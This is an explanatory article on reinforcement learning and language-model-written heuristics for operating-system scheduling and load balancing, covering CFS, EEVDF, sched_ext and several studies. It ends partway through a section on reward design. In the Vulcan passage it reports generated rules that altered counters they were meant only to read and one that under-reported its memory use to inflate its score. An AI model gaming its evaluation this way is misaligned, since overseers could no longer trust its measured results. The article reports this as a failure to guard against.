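# Reinforcement learning for scheduling and load balancing in operating systems: shifting workloads and the risks of real-time use

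## How operating systems share processors, and how a controller can learn to do it

An operating system shares a computer's hardware among the programs running on it. Many times a second, its scheduler picks which task runs on which processor core, and for how long. A busy machine has more tasks ready to run than cores, so some task is always waiting. Programmers have nearly always written the rules for these choices by hand. Such a rule is called a heuristic, for example "run whichever task has had the least processor time so far".

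Over the past decade, researchers have tried letting software learn the rule from experience. They usually use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. This produces a learned controller, which is software that makes resource decisions with a model fitted to data. Such controllers have two standing problems. First, the workload (the stream of tasks or requests a system receives, including their number, frequency, length and type) keeps changing, so a controller soon has to act in conditions that its training did not cover. Second, a controller's mistakes immediately slow down a running system.

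The argument for learning a scheduling rule is that heuristics are rigid. *LDOS*, an article by a team from four American universities for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, argues that hand-tuned rules contain assumptions about workloads and hardware that were reasonable when someone wrote them but no longer hold. Its complaint that Linux still schedules with an algorithm first proposed in 1995 is weaker and a little unfair, since Linux only began moving to that algorithm in version 6.6. The article also acknowledges that a learned rule needs a lot of data, that a wrong decision deep inside the operating system can be both hard to detect and catastrophic, and that running the model takes time that may cancel the gain.

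### What a scheduler decides

Suppose a task on an eight-core machine has just become ready to run, perhaps because the data it was waiting for has arrived. The scheduler picks a core for it, and the task joins that core's run queue, the list of tasks waiting for that core. When the core is free, the scheduler picks a task from the queue and gives it a time slice, the longest it may run before another task gets a turn. Interrupting a task when its time slice ends is a form of preemption. Over time, some queues grow long while others empty, and the scheduler has to decide whether to move waiting tasks to other cores, which is called migration. Load balancing is the effort to keep any core from being overloaded while others are idle.

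Preemption and migration both take time. To switch tasks, a core must save the state of one and load the state of another. The new task's data then pushes the old task's data out of the cache, the small, fast memory beside the core. A migrated task leaves its cached data behind. Linux therefore counts a task as "cache hot" for half a millisecond after it last ran, by default, and is less likely to move it during that time, according to *Tuning the task scheduler*, a manual from the Linux distributor SUSE.

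Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems*, measured the effect of these mechanisms. They ran 9,463 short cloud functions on 50 cores under four simple hand-written schemes, and timed how long each scheme took to finish 99% of them. Assigning tasks to the cores in turn and running each one to the end took 388 seconds. Preempting any task that had run for a second cut that to 294 seconds. Moving queued tasks from the longest queue to the shortest, with no preemption, took 268 seconds, and combining the two took 254. On this workload at least, hand-written rules cut the time by about a third without any learning.

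Those totals don't show the drawback of preemption. Zhao and colleagues split a task's total time into latency, from its arrival until it first runs, and runtime, from then until it finishes. Preemption lowers the latency of short tasks by getting them onto a core sooner. But an interrupted task's runtime includes the time it spends waiting for another turn, so a cloud customer who pays by runtime also pays for that waiting.

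The migration scheme in this experiment also shows how many arbitrary numbers a heuristic can contain. It acted only when the busiest core had more than 20 tasks queued and the gap between the longest and shortest queues exceeded 25% of the longest, and it then moved half the difference. Another workload might well need different numbers.

### CFS, EEVDF and FIFO

The simplest policy, first in, first out (FIFO), runs tasks in order of arrival and lets each one finish. It loses almost no time switching between tasks, but one long task at the head of a queue delays every short task behind it. Linux keeps a version of FIFO for time-critical programs.

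The Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS), for many years the Linux default, aims to give every task its fair share of the processor. It keeps a running total of each task's processor time, called the virtual runtime, and always runs the task with the smallest total. The total grows more slowly for high-priority tasks, so they run more often. To set time slices, CFS divides a target period among the waiting tasks by weight. With a period of 6 milliseconds, the default that SUSE gives, three tasks of equal weight get 2 milliseconds each.

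Its successor, Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First (EEVDF), also aims to give tasks equal shares of processor time but chooses the next task differently, as the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* explains. For each task it computes a lag, the difference between the processor time the task should have had and the time it got. Only tasks with a lag of zero or more, meaning they have not exceeded their share, are eligible to run. EEVDF picks the eligible task with the earliest virtual deadline, and a task that asks for a shorter slice gets an earlier deadline. A program that needs the processor soon but briefly can therefore run ahead of others without taking more than its share overall. Linux began replacing CFS with EEVDF in version 6.6 and finished in 6.12, as heise online's *Linux 6.12* reported.

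In measurements by Zhao and colleagues, CFS and EEVDF had lower latency but longer runtimes than FIFO. FIFO would therefore be a poor choice for a web service, but it might be the best of the three for an overnight batch of calculations.

### What sched_ext changed

Until recently, anyone who wanted a different Linux scheduler had to alter the kernel, the core of the operating system, then rebuild it and restart the machine. Version 6.12 added sched_ext, which lets developers load a custom scheduler into a running kernel. They write the scheduler as a set of small BPF programs, which the kernel checks before accepting. Kernel developers merged sched_ext "after a year of controversy" (Corbet, 2024, *The rest of the 6.12 merge window*). According to heise online, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, had indicated that he would take the code over the objections of the regular scheduler's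 maintainers if the two sides could not agree. Tejun Heo, who submitted it, listed three aims in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.12'*: easier experiments, schedulers built for a single application, and swapping policies in production without disruption.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* describes the scheduling cycle. When a task wakes, the kernel calls the loaded program, which suggests a core and then puts the task in a dispatch queue. Each core has its own queue, all cores share another, and the program can create more. A core that needs work checks its own queue, then the shared one. If both are empty, the kernel calls the program again to supply a task. An administrator can unload the scheduler at any moment. If it fails with an error or leaves a runnable task stalled, the kernel removes it and returns every task to the default scheduler, so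 a bad learned controller does not have to bring down the machine. The merge for Linux 7.3 in August 2026, recorded in the *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*, completed support for nesting, where one sched_ext scheduler hands a group of tasks to another.

Meta (2026) described a scheduler that its engineers wrote for the production servers that choose advertisements. It splits the cores into a pool for urgent work and a pool for everything else, and adjusts the size of each pool with load. At the retrieval stage, requests at the 99th percentile of latency became 28% faster. That comparison set an older kernel with CFS against a newer kernel with sched_ext, so some of the gain may have come from other kernel changes. Two later updates changed only the scheduling policy and cut this kind of delay by a further 60%, a gain that is easier to attribute to the scheduler. Each update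 shipped in days, whereas a kernel change would have taken months. Meta's policy is a heuristic, not a learned policy, and was written by people who knew what each thread was for. It is therefore a harder standard for a learned controller to meet than the Linux default.

### Reinforcement learning on two cores

Suppose a machine has two cores. Core A has three tasks in its queue and core B has one, and each task needs one step of processor time. A new task of the same length arrives, and no others follow. The controller must send the new task to A or B.

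The state is what the controller observes, here the pair of queue lengths (3, 1), and the action is what it chooses to do. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. After each step, the controller receives a reward, a number that rates the current situation. One convenient reward is minus the number of unfinished tasks, which Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues used in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* to make jobs finish sooner on average.

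| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the task to core A | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −5.61 |
| Send the task to core B | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3.90 |

The two actions look equally good after one step and differ only later, so the controller tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The table uses γ = 0.9, so the return for core B is −3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.90.

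Scheduling can be modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. One family of methods estimates the return of every action in every state, called the Q-value, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Another family, policy gradient methods, directly raises the probability of actions that led to high returns instead of choosing actions by comparing estimates. A table could hold all these estimates or probabilities for two cores with short queues, but real systems have far too many states, so a neural network replaces the table.

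A hand-written rule, "join the shortest queue", would also have picked core B, so the example so far shows no benefit from learning. But suppose the single task on B needs six steps instead of one, and B will not preempt it. Placing the new task behind the three short ones on A then gives a better return, about −9.7 against −11.7, but the shortest-queue rule still picks B. Queue lengths are the same in both cases, so a learned controller can do better only if its state also contains some hint of the long task, such as how long it has already been running. Real schedulers face this problem all the time, because task lengths are rarely known in advance.

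### Exploration, and whose experience counts

A controller starts with no information about which action is better, and if it always takes the one that currently looks best, it may never find out. If one task gets stuck behind a long job on core B, for example, the controller could stop using B for good. It must therefore sometimes try actions whose effect is uncertain, which is called exploration. Exploring in a simulator uses only computing time, but on a live machine it makes some tasks wait longer than they needed to. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, write that a controller performs poorly while exploring and is useful only once that phase is over. They also note that policies trained in simulators often do badly in the real system because the two differ.

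Learning methods also differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy method learns only from decisions made by the policy it is currently improving. The controller runs for a while and records what happened, then the method adjusts the policy by one step and discards the records, because they describe the old policy. An off-policy method stores its records in a replay buffer and can keep learning from decisions that an older policy made. In the two-core example, only the off-policy method could learn from last week's log of which tasks went where.

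Off-policy learning needs less fresh experience, but Hamadanian and colleagues point out that its training is more often unstable, is more sensitive to its settings, and can end in a worse policy. On-policy methods tend to be steadier, but they need much more interaction with the live system and easily lose old behaviour because they discard old data. Neither is the obvious choice when the workload keeps shifting.

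### Where the controller sits

Learned controllers work at three levels, and the time between decisions differs greatly among them. The lowest is the kernel's scheduler. Above it are agents on cloud nodes, small management programs that run on each server beside the customers' work. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, built three that learn: one lends out idle cores, another moves little-used memory elsewhere, and the third raises the processor's clock speed when that would help. The highest level covers many machines. There, a cluster scheduler assigns jobs to servers, and a request proxy chooses which server should answer each incoming request. Hamadanian and colleagues simulated a proxy that sends a duplicate request to a second server when the first is slow, with a controller that decides how long to wait before sending it.

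| Place | Example | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel scheduler | CFS or EEVDF | Every wake-up and every expired slice, often a few milliseconds or less |
| Kernel scheduler, through sched_ext | Zhao and colleagues | 20 ms to place tasks, 500 ms to set slices and rebalance |
| Agent on a cloud node | Wang and colleagues | 25 ms for cores, 100 ms for memory, 1 s for clock speed |
| Request proxy (simulated) | Hamadanian and colleagues | 500 ms |
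| Cluster scheduler | Decima | Typically seconds |

These intervals limit which controllers are practical. Decima, a learned cluster scheduler, takes just under 15 milliseconds on average to reach a decision, which is negligible when decisions are seconds apart. In a kernel handing out 2-millisecond slices, seven tasks could have run in that time. The learned sched_ext scheduler therefore places tasks in batches. Moving the decision to a central service with more computing power does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues observe that such a service would keep predicting behaviour that had already happened, and that the raw data is too bulky to send, since scanning the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 megabytes a minute.

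### From simulated clusters to Linux

The modern line of work started at the cluster level in 2016 with DeepRM, the system in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its network was tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. It scheduled invented jobs in a simulated cluster, was given each job's length and resource needs in advance, and could not preempt a job once it had started. It still matched the standard heuristics and often beat them. Without being programmed to, it learned to hold some jobs back even when there was room to run them. At a load of 110%, it did this in 23.4% of time steps. The jobs it held back were nearly always large, and the space went to small ones that arrived soon after.

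Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to real machines in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. They trained a scheduler called Decima in simulation and then ran it on a 25-node cluster, where jobs finished at least 21% sooner on average than under the best hand-tuned heuristic. Like DeepRM, Decima never preempted running tasks. They also tested it on a workload that differed from its training. With jobs arriving every 45 seconds, a version trained for that rate averaged 65.4 seconds per job, compared with 91.2 for the tuned heuristic. A version trained on arrivals every 75 seconds averaged 104.8 seconds, worse than the heuristic, but training on a mixture of rates reduced the average to 82.3.

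sched_ext made the same experiments much easier to run on a single machine. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) combined sched_ext with language-model agents. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning that places, preempts and rebalances tasks on a real Linux server and performs competitively with CFS, EEVDF and FIFO.

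## Choosing which decisions to hand to a learned controller

A learned controller can be given much less power than Zhao and colleagues gave theirs. The most cautious option is to have it copy the existing load balancer. With more freedom, it can adjust the numbers inside a hand-written policy or pick one of several ready-made schedulers to run the machine. With the most freedom, it makes each decision itself. Giving the controller less power limits both the damage from a bad model and the possible gains from a good one.

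### The case for learning, and its costs

The Learning-Directed Operating System (LDOS) project aims to rebuild the operating system around learned policies, and its SIGOPS article describes failures of the current rules. Linux sometimes leaves cores idle while tasks wait to run, and it can take seconds to set up large memory pages whose benefit never justifies the delay. The most persuasive example is a consumer robot that works reliably when only its navigation program is running. When an object-detection program runs alongside it, the operating system misses the navigation program's deadlines and the robot fails, even though the hardware has spare capacity. A developer can set priorities and deadlines by hand, but those settings fail when other programs make unpredictable demands.

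The idle cores are weaker evidence. In *Machine Learning for Load Balancing in the Linux Kernel*, Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) attribute them to bugs, such as incorrect handling of the machine's memory layout, and note that the people who found these bugs also fixed some of them. Fixing a bug takes much less work than training a model.

LDOS also objects that each part of the kernel makes decisions separately. The processor scheduler uses no measurements from storage or the network, so it wastes time on tasks about to stall. A learned policy could combine many of these signals, though someone would first have to collect them from across the kernel.

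The same article warns that collecting detailed measurements at a high rate burdens the system that supplies them. It also warns that training minimizes average error, which may not capture every state an operator wants to avoid, so a model can do well overall and still behave badly on some inputs. How much these problems and prediction time matter depends on how often the model runs and what it controls.

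### Copying the existing balancer

When a Linux core pulls work from a busier one, CFS checks each candidate task before moving it. Some conditions rule out a move. If none applies, CFS estimates whether the move would waste cached data or take the task farther from its memory, since each processor socket on a large server has its own nearby memory. Chen and colleagues replaced only this estimate with a neural network, which could allow or block moves that CFS was already considering but could not initiate any.

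They recorded 500,000 of these checks while the machine ran at roughly 50%, 100% and 200% of its capacity, then trained the network to reproduce the results. It had 15 inputs, including the load and queue length of both cores, and one hidden layer of 10 nodes. This is imitation learning, with no reward and no exploration. Kernel code generally avoids floating-point arithmetic, so they also wrote an integer-only version, which ran 17% faster. In the running kernel, more than 99% of the network's decisions matched those of CFS. The average load-balancing pass took 13% longer, at 16.4 microseconds instead of 14.5.

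The 99% figure measures how closely the network's decisions match those of CFS. A perfect copy would score 100% but would make the same decisions as CFS slightly more slowly. If the network made a better choice than CFS, that choice would count as an error.

A model can also match CFS often and still be useless. If CFS rejected 95 of every 100 moves it considered, a model that rejected every move would match it 95% of the time without ever balancing any load. Chen and colleagues note that the mix of decisions changes with the load, but they don't give separate match rates for approved and rejected moves. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, since one bad migration changes the queues that every later decision depends on.

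Running times are better evidence, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in them overall. Over 20 runs each, a data-compression benchmark averaged 38.7 seconds with the network and 40.7 with CFS, while a financial benchmark averaged 18.9 seconds with the network and 18.5 with CFS. That was a reasonable result for what they called a first step, with reinforcement learning to follow. They also found an early sign that workload shift could cause trouble. A model trained only under high load matched CFS 99% of the time in its own evaluation, but 85% of the time on an idle system.

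Huang (2025) tried the idea using sched_ext instead of a modified kernel. In the abstract of his conference talk, he reports that the learned balancer can beat EEVDF "for certain workloads", but he doesn't name them or give the size of the gain. *Towards Agentic OS* found no improvement over EEVDF from a pre-trained balancer when compiling the Linux kernel, probably because such models need retraining for each machine and workload. These results don't justify expecting a general gain.

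Imitation can help more when the scheduler in use is cruder than the one being copied. The sched_ext scheduler scx_rusty is a candidate. Notes titled *scx rusty* quote David Vernet, one of its developers, as saying that it evaluates a migration only by the effect on load imbalance, although the true overhead depends on many things. Further development notes, *sched_ext(5)*, describe adding a model of the kernel's migration check to scx_rusty. Migrations fell, and a kernel build took 4 minutes 24 seconds, reportedly faster than before, but this was a single timing. The code also allows a migration only if the model's output is exactly 1. Networks of this type usually output a fraction between 0 and 1, so the code may have blocked nearly every migration.

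### Tuning the numbers in a hand-written policy

Many heuristics have a sensible form but arbitrary numbers, like the 20-task threshold in the migration scheme of Zhao and colleagues. A learned controller can set those numbers and leave the rest of the heuristic unchanged.

Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for a cluster scheduler in *Learning to Score*. Such schedulers rule out the servers that cannot run a job, then rate each remaining server with several scoring functions. They multiply each score by a weight and send the job to the server with the highest total. Suppose server X scores 0.9 for having the job's data nearby and 0.2 for spare capacity, while server Y scores 0.3 and 0.7. With both weights set to 1, X wins 1.1 to 1.0. If the weight on spare capacity is doubled, Y wins 1.7 to 1.3.

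Their controller set the weights for eight such functions. In each experiment it started from the default weights and could try four more sets, and its state included the results of earlier tries. The reward came only at the end and equalled the best score's percentage improvement over the default. They gave the controller only a coarse description of the cluster and workload, to keep it from memorizing which weights suited each training case.

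On clusters and workloads like those in training, the learned weights scored 33% better than fixed ones. On larger clusters with some unfamiliar hardware and workloads, the gain shrank to 20%. There, the controller beat the best ordinary search method, which had the same number of tries but no training, by only 6%. This implies that ordinary search had already gained roughly 13% over the fixed weights, so most of the benefit came from tuning the weights at all, and a smaller part came from reinforcement learning. All the results come from a simulator, with ten experiments in each group.

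*TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), earlier called OS-R1, used reinforcement learning to train language models to choose the options for building the Linux kernel. There are more than 18,000 options, and the kernel fails to compile or start with many combinations of them. At each step, the model proposed a group of candidate changes, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

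During training, Lin and colleagues had another language model estimate the effect of each change, because measuring it would have required rebuilding the kernel, restarting the machine and running a benchmark. They also rewarded correctly formatted answers and valid settings. Removing the reward for valid settings reduced the share of resulting kernels that compiled and started from 93.8% to 63.3%.

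In real benchmarks, the kernel then scored 5.6% higher than the default on UnixBench, a general test of system speed, although its score for shell commands fell by about 4%. With DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model without this specialized training, the gain was 3.7%. Even with the full set of rewards, about one configuration in 16 failed to compile or start. That failure rate is tolerable on a test machine where someone checks each kernel before using it, but these options are unsuitable for a controller that adjusts a live system.

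### Selecting among ready-made schedulers

A learned controller can also choose among existing schedulers instead of making individual scheduling decisions itself. *Mixture-of-Schedulers* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the Adaptive Scheduling Agent, which chooses among EEVDF and seven sched_ext schedulers. A classifier uses measurements such as processor utilization, queue length and disk activity to estimate which known type of workload is running. The agent then looks up the best scheduler for that type in a table made for the particular machine, and loads it. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so the agent is a learned controller but does not use reinforcement learning.

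If the agent acted on every reading, brief disturbances would make it switch back and forth. It therefore adds up the probabilities from recent readings, ignoring low ones and giving older ones less weight. For a workload type c, the total over a window of W readings is

A(c) = Σ p(t,c) × α^(W−t),

where p(t,c) is the probability given to c at reading t, and α is a number below 1. Take a window of three readings with α = 0.8. Two readings of "game" at 0.9, followed by one of "compilation" at 0.8, give totals of about 1.30 and 0.80, so the agent stays with the scheduler for games. If the next reading is also "compilation" at 0.8, the oldest one drops out and the totals become 0.58 and 1.44, so it switches. In tests, windows shorter than 4 seconds caused too much switching and windows longer than 10 seconds made the agent slow to react. The final design uses 6 seconds, and it also enforces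 a pause between switches.

Wang, Jia and colleagues tested the agent on ten virtual machines with 28 workloads, each pairing an interactive program, such as a game or web browser, with heavy background work. It beat EEVDF in 86.4% of runs, and its score was 8.83% higher on average. It ranked first among the available schedulers in 45.4% of runs and in the top three in 78.9%. The agent used 1.45% of one core and about 300 megabytes of memory. Its decisions took 18 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% took at least 380 milliseconds, which would be far too long for a controller that had to place each task.

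The 8.83% gain is in a score that the team designed to represent user experience, not in speed. Six of the ten machines were new to the agent, but the 28 workloads were the same throughout. The results therefore support moving the agent to new hardware, after some calibration there, but provide little evidence about workloads that match none of its known types, for which the table has no correct entry.

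Still, a wrong selection is usually easy to correct. In *Towards Agentic OS*, language-model agents chose among existing schedulers by trial and error. Their first choice for a scheduling benchmark performed poorly, but after three rounds of feedback they settled on scx_rusty, which cut 99th-percentile latency to less than half of EEVDF's. A selector can do little better than the schedulers on its list, except by switching between them partway through a job.

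### Making each decision

Full control removes that limit. DeepRM learned to hold back large jobs without being programmed to, and only a controller that makes individual decisions can learn this sort of behaviour. Such a controller could also, in principle, respond to a change in the workload at its next decision instead of waiting for a classifier to recognize it.

A learned controller that assigns tasks to cores directly incurs prediction overhead far more often than one that selects among hand-written schedulers. If the selector makes a poor choice for the workload, a competent scheduler still places the tasks. The direct controller has no such fallback, so if it misjudges the state of the queues, it can keep sending tasks to the wrong core.

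### Having a language model write the rule

All of these options run a trained model while the system operates. The main alternative is to have a language model write a heuristic in advance as ordinary code. Scheduling a task then requires no model predictions, and engineers can read the heuristic.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built PolicySmith, which they describe in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* In each round, a language model writes 25 candidate rules, a test program scores them, and the best two so far become examples for the next round. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best of the 500 candidates. The researchers tried it on caching, where the rule decides which stored item to discard. Each finished rule matched or beat all 14 standard methods on the recorded workload used to develop it. One search took 5.5 hours of processor time, and eight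 searches cost about $7 in model fees.

Kernel code was harder to generate. When PolicySmith wrote congestion-control rules for Linux, only 63% passed the kernel's safety check on the first attempt, and another 19% passed after the model received the error messages. The rules that ran used between 23% and 98% of the available bandwidth, so passing the check did not show that a rule would perform well.

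*Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which presents the same group's next system, describes how generated code can go wrong. When a coding agent wrote ten caching rules with few restrictions, four altered internal counters that they were only supposed to read, and one contained a memory bug that testing never triggered. In a separate search, the best rule under-reported its memory use, which let it store more items than the cache could hold and inflated its score. Vulcan therefore confines the language model to writing small decision functions in a restricted language without pointers or unlimited loops. Any valid program in that language finishes and handles memory safely, though it can still make bad decisions.

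Unlike PolicySmith and Vulcan, *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) schedules processors. It used language models to write complete sched_ext schedulers, each for one program running alone or beside one type of background work on a given machine. The generated schedulers beat EEVDF in all 120 combinations, by 26.5% on average. The measure was 99th-percentile latency for three of the four programs and throughput for the fourth.

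A scheduler can easily speed up the favoured program by starving everything else. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted a scheduler only if the background work also kept a set share of the speed it had under EEVDF. In one test with the database Redis, 99th-percentile latency fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the background work kept 89% of its speed.

EEVDF was a fairly easy baseline to beat, though. In one comparison running Redis, two hand-written sched_ext schedulers outperformed the generated one. Average latency, which was not the target, got worse in nine of 90 cases. The generated rules are very specific. The one for Redis identifies both Redis and the background program by name, so it would not hold back a different program that competed for the processor. Zhang and colleagues say that the schedulers need longer stress tests and further safeguards before production use.

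Generated code therefore removes the overhead of prediction but does not solve the problem of workload shift. A fixed rule cannot learn from new conditions, so someone has to notice the change and run the search again. Dwivedula and colleagues acknowledge that the old rule stays in use, with degraded performance, until a better one is ready. This is probably a good trade-off for a stable, well-understood workload.

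### Which option fits which decision

How often the system has to make a decision is one of the main factors in whether to hand it to a learned controller. Even the Adaptive Scheduling Agent's classifier, which takes about 1 millisecond, would use about a third of a core's time if it ran before every 2-millisecond slice.

The choice also depends on whether an error can be undone. Meta replaces its scheduling policy by restarting one process, so a poor policy need not last long. A migrated task can return to its old core with little overhead. But a robot's missed deadline can't be reversed. Guardrails, which are run-time checks that trigger a corrective action, help only if they act before the damage is done.

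The reward also matters, because a controller can improve only what is measured, and convenient measures are often poor ones. A web service can time its own requests, but the kernel has data only on tasks and queues. If the reward covers only one program's latency, the controller can earn a high reward while starving the other programs.

An existing heuristic may already be good. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *sched ext status and plans*, the hand-written scheduler scx_layered was running on more than a million machines by 2024, with significant performance gains. If EEVDF is unsatisfactory, it makes sense to try a scheduler like that before training a learned one.

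None of these studies compares all the options on the same machine and workload, so the recommendations below are judgments. The first two rows override the others.

| Time between decisions | Can an error be undone? | Can the reward be measured? | Existing heuristic | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No | Any | Any | Keep the heuristic, and use learning only for advice or offline analysis |
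| Any | Yes | No | Good, but in use elsewhere | Imitate it at most |
| Microseconds | Mostly | Yes, in offline tests | Poor for a known, stable workload | Have a language model write a rule, then test it |
| Milliseconds | Yes, at a small cost | Yes, promptly | Poor, and the workload varies | Let a learned controller make each decision, within limits |
| Seconds | Yes, by switching back | Yes | Several good ones, each for a different workload | Select among them |
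| Minutes or longer | Yes, by restoring the old values | Yes, but slowly | Sound in form, with badly chosen numbers | Tune the numbers, trying ordinary search first |

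## Building a learned scheduler: a worked case

Few learned controllers make every scheduling decision themselves, but the one Zhao and colleagues built on sched_ext does. It chooses a core for each task, sets the time slice and decides where displaced tasks go. They published the reward formulas, the resources training required and detailed results, including some that count against the design.

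The tasks are serverless functions, short programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. In Microsoft Azure's records, 80% of them last less than a second (Zhao, Weng and colleagues, 2024, *In Serverless, OS Scheduler Choice Costs Money*). Amazon's service bills for elapsed time, so if a function computes for a millisecond and then waits a minute for a database, its owner pays for the whole minute. *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* (2025) reports that scheduling can significantly change performance and cost when a function's running time is close to the operating system's timer interval.

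Preemption lowers latency but lengthens runtime, so Zhao and colleagues trained two policies with the same basic design but different rewards, one for low latency and one for low runtime.

### Two networks at different speeds

The test server had 64 logical cores. Fifty of them ran functions, and the rest ran the scheduler, the neural networks and background work. When a function becomes ready, a BPF program in the kernel puts it in a global queue. Every 20 milliseconds, a scheduler process outside the kernel empties that queue, and a network named Core_Net picks one of the 50 cores for each function. The function joins the back of that core's queue. If the function uses up its time slice before finishing, it goes to the back again.

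Every 500 milliseconds, a second network, Slice_Net, picks one time slice for the whole machine from five options. Four are 32, 174, 390 and 1,633 milliseconds, the 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of function length in the researchers' sample. The fifth is 8 milliseconds for the latency policy, while the runtime policy can instead let functions run to completion. The researchers therefore built part of each policy's behaviour into its options before training.

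Rebalancing happens on the same 500-millisecond schedule, but a hand-written rule triggers it. The rule finds the shortest queue, of length Lmin, and compares every other queue, of length L, with it. It takes tasks from a core if either of these conditions holds:

- Lmin = 0 and L ≥ 2
- L > 10 and L − Lmin ≥ 5

It then removes half the difference from the back of the longer queue, and Core_Net picks new cores for those tasks. With queues of 12 and 4, for example, it would remove four tasks, but with queues of 10 and 4 it would do nothing. Zhao and colleagues found the numbers 2, 10 and 5 by trying different values on the training workload. Learning therefore affects where the displaced tasks go, but fixed thresholds still determine whether they move.

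A single network would have had to choose among every combination of core and time slice. Splitting the job keeps each list of actions short and lets the slower decision run less often.

Both are deep Q-networks, which estimate the Q-value of every available action. After an action, training moves the network's estimate towards

r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. A second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, supplies the Q-value in this target, because a target that changed at every step could make training unstable. Learning is off-policy, from a replay buffer.

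Core_Net has one refinement, a dueling network design. It estimates the value of the state as a whole and, separately, how much better or worse than average each core would be, then adds the two. This helps when many actions are about equally good, as they often are with 50 similar cores. Core_Net has one output per core, so a machine with a different number of cores would need a new network.

### What the networks observe

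The state includes counts of the functions that have not started, have started and have finished, along with running totals of latency, runtime and preemptions. Zhao and colleagues list each core's queue length in their summary of the state but omit it from their later description of the network's inputs. The queue lengths are almost certainly among the inputs, since Core_Net could not otherwise distinguish a busy core from an idle one.

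The state omits how long each core's current function has been running. In the earlier two-core example, a controller needed this information to avoid queueing a task behind a long job. Some functions in the training workload run for 25 seconds, and Core_Net cannot distinguish a core that has just started one from a core that is about to become free. The researchers reasonably assume that nobody knows a function's total length in advance, but the scheduler could measure the time already spent. Without that measurement, Core_Net has to rely mainly on queue lengths, and preemption and rebalancing have to correct its mistakes.

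### Little's law and the latency reward

A function's latency becomes known only when it first runs, which may be long after the decision that caused the delay. A reward needs something that the scheduler can measure at every step. Little's law provides it:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in a queue, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one waits. Suppose three functions arrive during a 10-second period and wait 0, 2 and 4 seconds. The total wait is 6 seconds, so on average 6/10 = 0.6 functions are waiting. The arrival rate is 3/10 = 0.3 per second and the average wait is 6/3 = 2 seconds, so 0.6 = 0.3 × 2.

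*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. Suppose N items arrive in a period of length T, and A is the area under a graph of the number of waiting items against time. Then the average number waiting is L = A/T, the arrival rate is λ = N/T and the average wait is W = A/N, so L = λW. The same area gives both averages because each item adds to it for as long as it waits.

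For the scheduler, this means that

total latency = ∫ N(t) dt,

where N(t) is now the number of functions that have arrived but not started at time t. Keeping this number low keeps the total latency low. Zhao and colleagues introduce the law as a statement about long-term averages under a stable arrival rate, which would be a poor fit for bursts of functions. They don't need that assumption. As Little shows, the formula is exact over any finite period that starts and ends with an empty queue, however unevenly the items arrive.

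Mao and colleagues used the same law to train Decima. After each action, the penalty was the number of jobs in the system multiplied by the time since the previous action. These penalties add up to the total time jobs spend in the system, so the reward matched the goal exactly.

An equally direct reward here would be minus the number of waiting functions. However, that number doesn't show where they are waiting. Ten functions queued on one core count the same as ten spread over ten cores. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined several measures into a single "pressure", P:

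waiting work = 2 ln(1 + N) + 0.5 ln(1 + Qmean) + ln(1 + Qmax)

imbalance = 0.5 × σ / max(1, Qmean) + 0.3 × Qmax / max(1, Qmean)

P = waiting work + imbalance

Qmean, Qmax and σ are the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the queue lengths. The reward is the change in a potential, Φ, from one step to the next:

Φ = −ln(1 + P)

r = Φ(next) − Φ(now)

In a simple two-core example, three functions are waiting on the first core and one on the second. If each core starts a function, the queues shrink to 2 and 0. If the scheduler also moves a waiting function from the first core to the second, each queue holds 1.

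| | Before | After, without a move | After, with a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue lengths | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Functions waiting | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting work | 5.15 | 3.64 | 3.24 |
| Imbalance | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Pressure | 5.85 | 4.74 | 3.54 |
| Potential | −1.925 | −1.748 | −1.512 |
| Reward | | 0.177 | 0.413 |

Two functions are waiting in both outcomes, but the reward is more than twice as high when the queues are even. This is sensible, since uneven queues would soon leave one core idle.

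### Problems with the latency reward

When the reward is the change in potential and later rewards aren't discounted, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward is the final potential minus the first. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) works through this cancellation for navigation tasks. In an episode that starts and ends with empty queues, both potentials are zero, so a terrible scheduler would get the same total as an excellent one.

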